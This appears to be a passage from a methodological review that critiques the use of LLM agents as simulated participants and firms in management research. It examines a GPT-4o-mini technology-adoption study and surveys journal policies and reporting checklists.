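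A wrong hypothesis does little damage if researchers go on to test it in a human experiment. But a simulation can also lead them to skip an experiment. A researcher who believed the result for large groups would have no reason to pay for an experiment with 30 people, and might miss the case in which the streetlight effect disappears.

Even a successful match can mean less than it appears to. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, compare each simulation with an imaginary one that ignores the treatment and always predicts an effect of zero. Suppose a training course raises managers' prices by 0.08 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05, and the researcher accepts any simulation within 0.20 of the human effect. The zero prediction passes if

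human effect + 1.645 × standard error < margin

Here the left side is 0.08 + 0.082 = 0.162, so a simulation could pass without responding to the course. When Shao and colleagues applied this check to GPT-4's predictions for a large set of survey experiments, 58 of 156 predicted effects matched the human ones within 0.20 standard deviations. A prediction of zero would also have matched in 42 of those 58 cases. The other 16 are evidence that GPT-4 anticipated how people respond, because a model that ignored the treatments would have produced only one or two such matches.

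Newer models can have the same problem. In two experiments on climate attitudes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched people's intentions in three of four comparisons, but predicting no effect would have matched in all four. In one of the experiments, learning how many Americans support action on global warming moved people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but moved the model's by only 0.065.

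### Judging a study of technology adoption

Qi, Guo and Qi (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Economic Agents?*, had GPT-4o-mini play 30 manufacturers deciding whether to buy software that finds defects in camera images of their products. Over five rounds, the share of firms that adopted it rose from 0% to 10%, 20%, 43% and then 50%. Qi and colleagues report that firm size had no significant effect on adoption, and that larger adopters cut a larger share of their inspection staff. They also suggest that the agents capture the limited rationality of real decision-makers.

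That last suggestion treats the agents as stand-ins for people. Elsewhere, Qi and colleagues say they have no evidence that the agents' decisions resemble those of real firms, and they recommend the method for generating hypotheses. The study should therefore count as theory-building. The prompt also addresses a single operations manager, so the simulation leaves out how a company would reach the decision.

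The benchmark is an economic theory that predicts the direction of effects rather than their amounts. It predicts that only firms above a certain size will adopt the technology, and that this threshold falls as the technology gets cheaper. Qi and colleagues test this by checking whether adoption rises over time, but rising adoption alone is not evidence for the threshold. A falling threshold also implies that large firms adopt first and smaller ones follow, yet in the last round the largest firms had the lowest adoption rate (40%, compared with 83% for small firms).

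They also did not calculate which firms would have gained by adopting the technology. In the last round, the hardware cost $500, less than 18 hours of an inspector's wages, and half the firms still refused. Those firms may have been right, since the technology also brought maintenance costs, lost production during installation and false alarms. Without the calculation, we can't tell whether they showed good judgement or were too cautious.

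The market has a more basic defect, which Qi and colleagues admit. Between the first and last rounds, the hardware price fell from $8,000 to $500, inspectors' wages rose from $18 to $28 an hour, accuracy improved from 92% to 99%, and adoption by competitors rose from 5% to 55%. Defects also became more expensive. Because every condition moved in favour of adoption, the experiment cannot show which one mattered, and a one-line rule could have produced the same upward trend. Yet when Qi and colleagues repeated the simulation at six temperature settings, adoption fell at least once in four of them. (In one of the four, garbled answers that counted as refusals may be the reason.)

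The prompt largely determined the result. The 50% adoption rate came from a prompt describing a practical manager. When the prompt described a rational profit-maximiser, every firm had adopted by the fourth round, and when it described a risk-averse family owner, none ever did. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that these personas define the behaviour, but argue that the three "bracket real-world adoption curves". The results range from 0% to 100%, so they would bracket any possible adoption rate.

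The practical manager's prompt supplied much of the behaviour that Qi and colleagues present as a discovery. They highlight anxiety about disrupted production, reluctance to change and attention to competitors. In the prompt, the manager "worries about disruption to existing workflows", is cautious about new technology and considers what competitors are doing. They also report 97 distinct reasons for the decisions, but they counted "production disruption during integration" and "risk of production disruption during integration" separately.

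Qi and colleagues did not test for memorisation. They suggest the model may have absorbed a "folk economics" from its training text, including the idea that firms buy more of something when it gets cheaper. The prompt tells the agent it is not an economist, but this can't remove what the model learned in training. One of their proposals for future work, a sudden price rise in the third round, would at least show whether the agents respond to the numbers or repeat a familiar story about technology spreading.

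The study doesn't compare its agents' decisions with human decisions or with a simple rule. The human comparison could use records of when manufacturers of different sizes bought inspection systems. The simple rule could be to adopt a system once its savings would repay its cost within a year.

The 150 decisions come from one run of 30 firms, all played by the same model, so the study is smaller than it looks. The finding about staff cuts uses 37 observations, the sum of the adopters in each round (0, 3, 6, 13 and 15), so firms that adopted early appear several times. The paper's adoption rates by firm size imply 18 adopters in the last round, but its overall rate implies 15, perhaps because one counts firms that had ever adopted and the other counts firms that said yes in that round. Either way, the 37 observations come from fewer than 20 firms. The smallest firms may also have only one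 or two inspectors, and if so, they could not cut a quarter of them as a large firm can.

Repeated runs would have shown how unstable the results are. Qi and colleagues ran the practical manager's prompt twice with 20 firms at the same temperature, once when testing personas and once when testing temperatures. In one run 50% of the firms adopted, and in the other 35% did. Across all six temperatures, adoption ranged from 30% to 50%, a spread of 20 percentage points, which is only slightly more than the 15-point difference between these two runs. The main experiment cost at most a dollar, so 50 repetitions would have cost at most $50.

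The evidence covers only GPT-4o-mini with these prompts. The strongest version of the main claim it supports is: "When the prompt described a cautious operations manager, GPT-4o-mini tended to adopt inspection technology more often as prices, wages, accuracy and competitors' behaviour all moved in the technology's favour. Under other descriptions of the manager, either every firm adopted it or none did."

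The study still offers a hypothesis worth testing, which is that real manufacturers may delay for the same reason its large firms often gave: installation would cost them more because it would interrupt a bigger production line. A researcher could first remove the remark about disruption from the prompt and see whether large firms still hesitate, then ask plant managers to choose between systems that differ only in how long installation stops production.

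### What journals and methodologists ask for

Management journals disagree on whether to accept simulated participants. The strictest rule comes from a group of operations management journals, whose *Shared Editorial Policies on AI* (2024) allow authors to use generative AI in collecting data, "but not to generate synthetic data". This appears to rule out LLM agents that stand in for human buyers. The policies cover AI as a research aid and exclude research about AI, so a test of software that might order a firm's stock may still be acceptable. They also forbid using AI as a source of "theories and arguments", which could be a problem for a researcher who takes a new mechanism from an agent's explanation.

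The Academy of Management, the main scholarly association in the field, relies on disclosure. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* requires authors to state whether they used AI at each of five stages, from developing the idea to writing the paper. They must also name the model, explain its purpose, acknowledge its limitations and confirm that they checked its output. The policy has no specific rule for simulated participants, so authors could comply without comparing their agents with real people. The *Strategic Management Journal* has published the GABE framework, and speakers on a Strategic Management Society (2026) panel discussed simulating strategic scenarios as something AI agents make possible.

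*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) lists 14 items for authors to report, including the exact model version and date of access, the settings, the prompts, any memory between sessions, human validation, the code and competing interests. A panel of 80 experts voted on the final list, and each item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to be included.

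Several items that matter a great deal for simulated firms did not reach that threshold and are optional, including the risk that the training data contained the test material, comparison with other models, and the reasons for the prompt's design. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) does recommend comparing models and versions, preferring open models so that researchers can inspect the training, and validating against current human data when attitudes may have changed.

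A checklist makes a weak study easier to recognise, but it doesn't make the study stronger. Qi and colleagues published their main prompts, settings, dates of access, error counts and code, and would satisfy most of the 14 items. Their openness is the reason a reader can discover that the prompt contained the anxiety they found. Journals therefore need to ask about the claim and the design as well as the software. A paper that uses LLM agents as firms or managers should disclose the following:

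- What the agents stand in for, which people, firms or AI systems the claim covers, and whether the researchers chose that claim before seeing the results.
- The exact model version, provider, dates of access, settings and memory, with any changes made during the study.
- Every prompt in full, including personas, hidden instructions and versions that the researchers tried and dropped.
- The rules of the market, the information each agent received, the conditions that changed together, and the calculation behind any benchmark.
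- The checks for memorisation and for whether the model recognised the experiment, including checks that failed.
- Which results people produced, which only agents produced, and who the people were. For each match, the paper should give the human effect and its standard error, so that readers can work out whether a prediction of zero would also have matched.
- Any correction based on human answers, and the size of the human sample behind it.
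- The number of models, prompts, independent runs and decisions, the unit of analysis, and the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers.
- How the researchers collected the agents' stated reasons, and any test of whether those reasons affected the choices.
- The code, the raw output, and all funding or free computing from AI companies. Tranchero and colleagues, for example, disclose that OpenAI gave them computing credits.
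- What happened when the researchers took their simulated hypotheses to people. Hullman and colleagues point out that if laboratories routinely published this, including the failures, the field could measure how well simulations pick out hypotheses that hold for humans.
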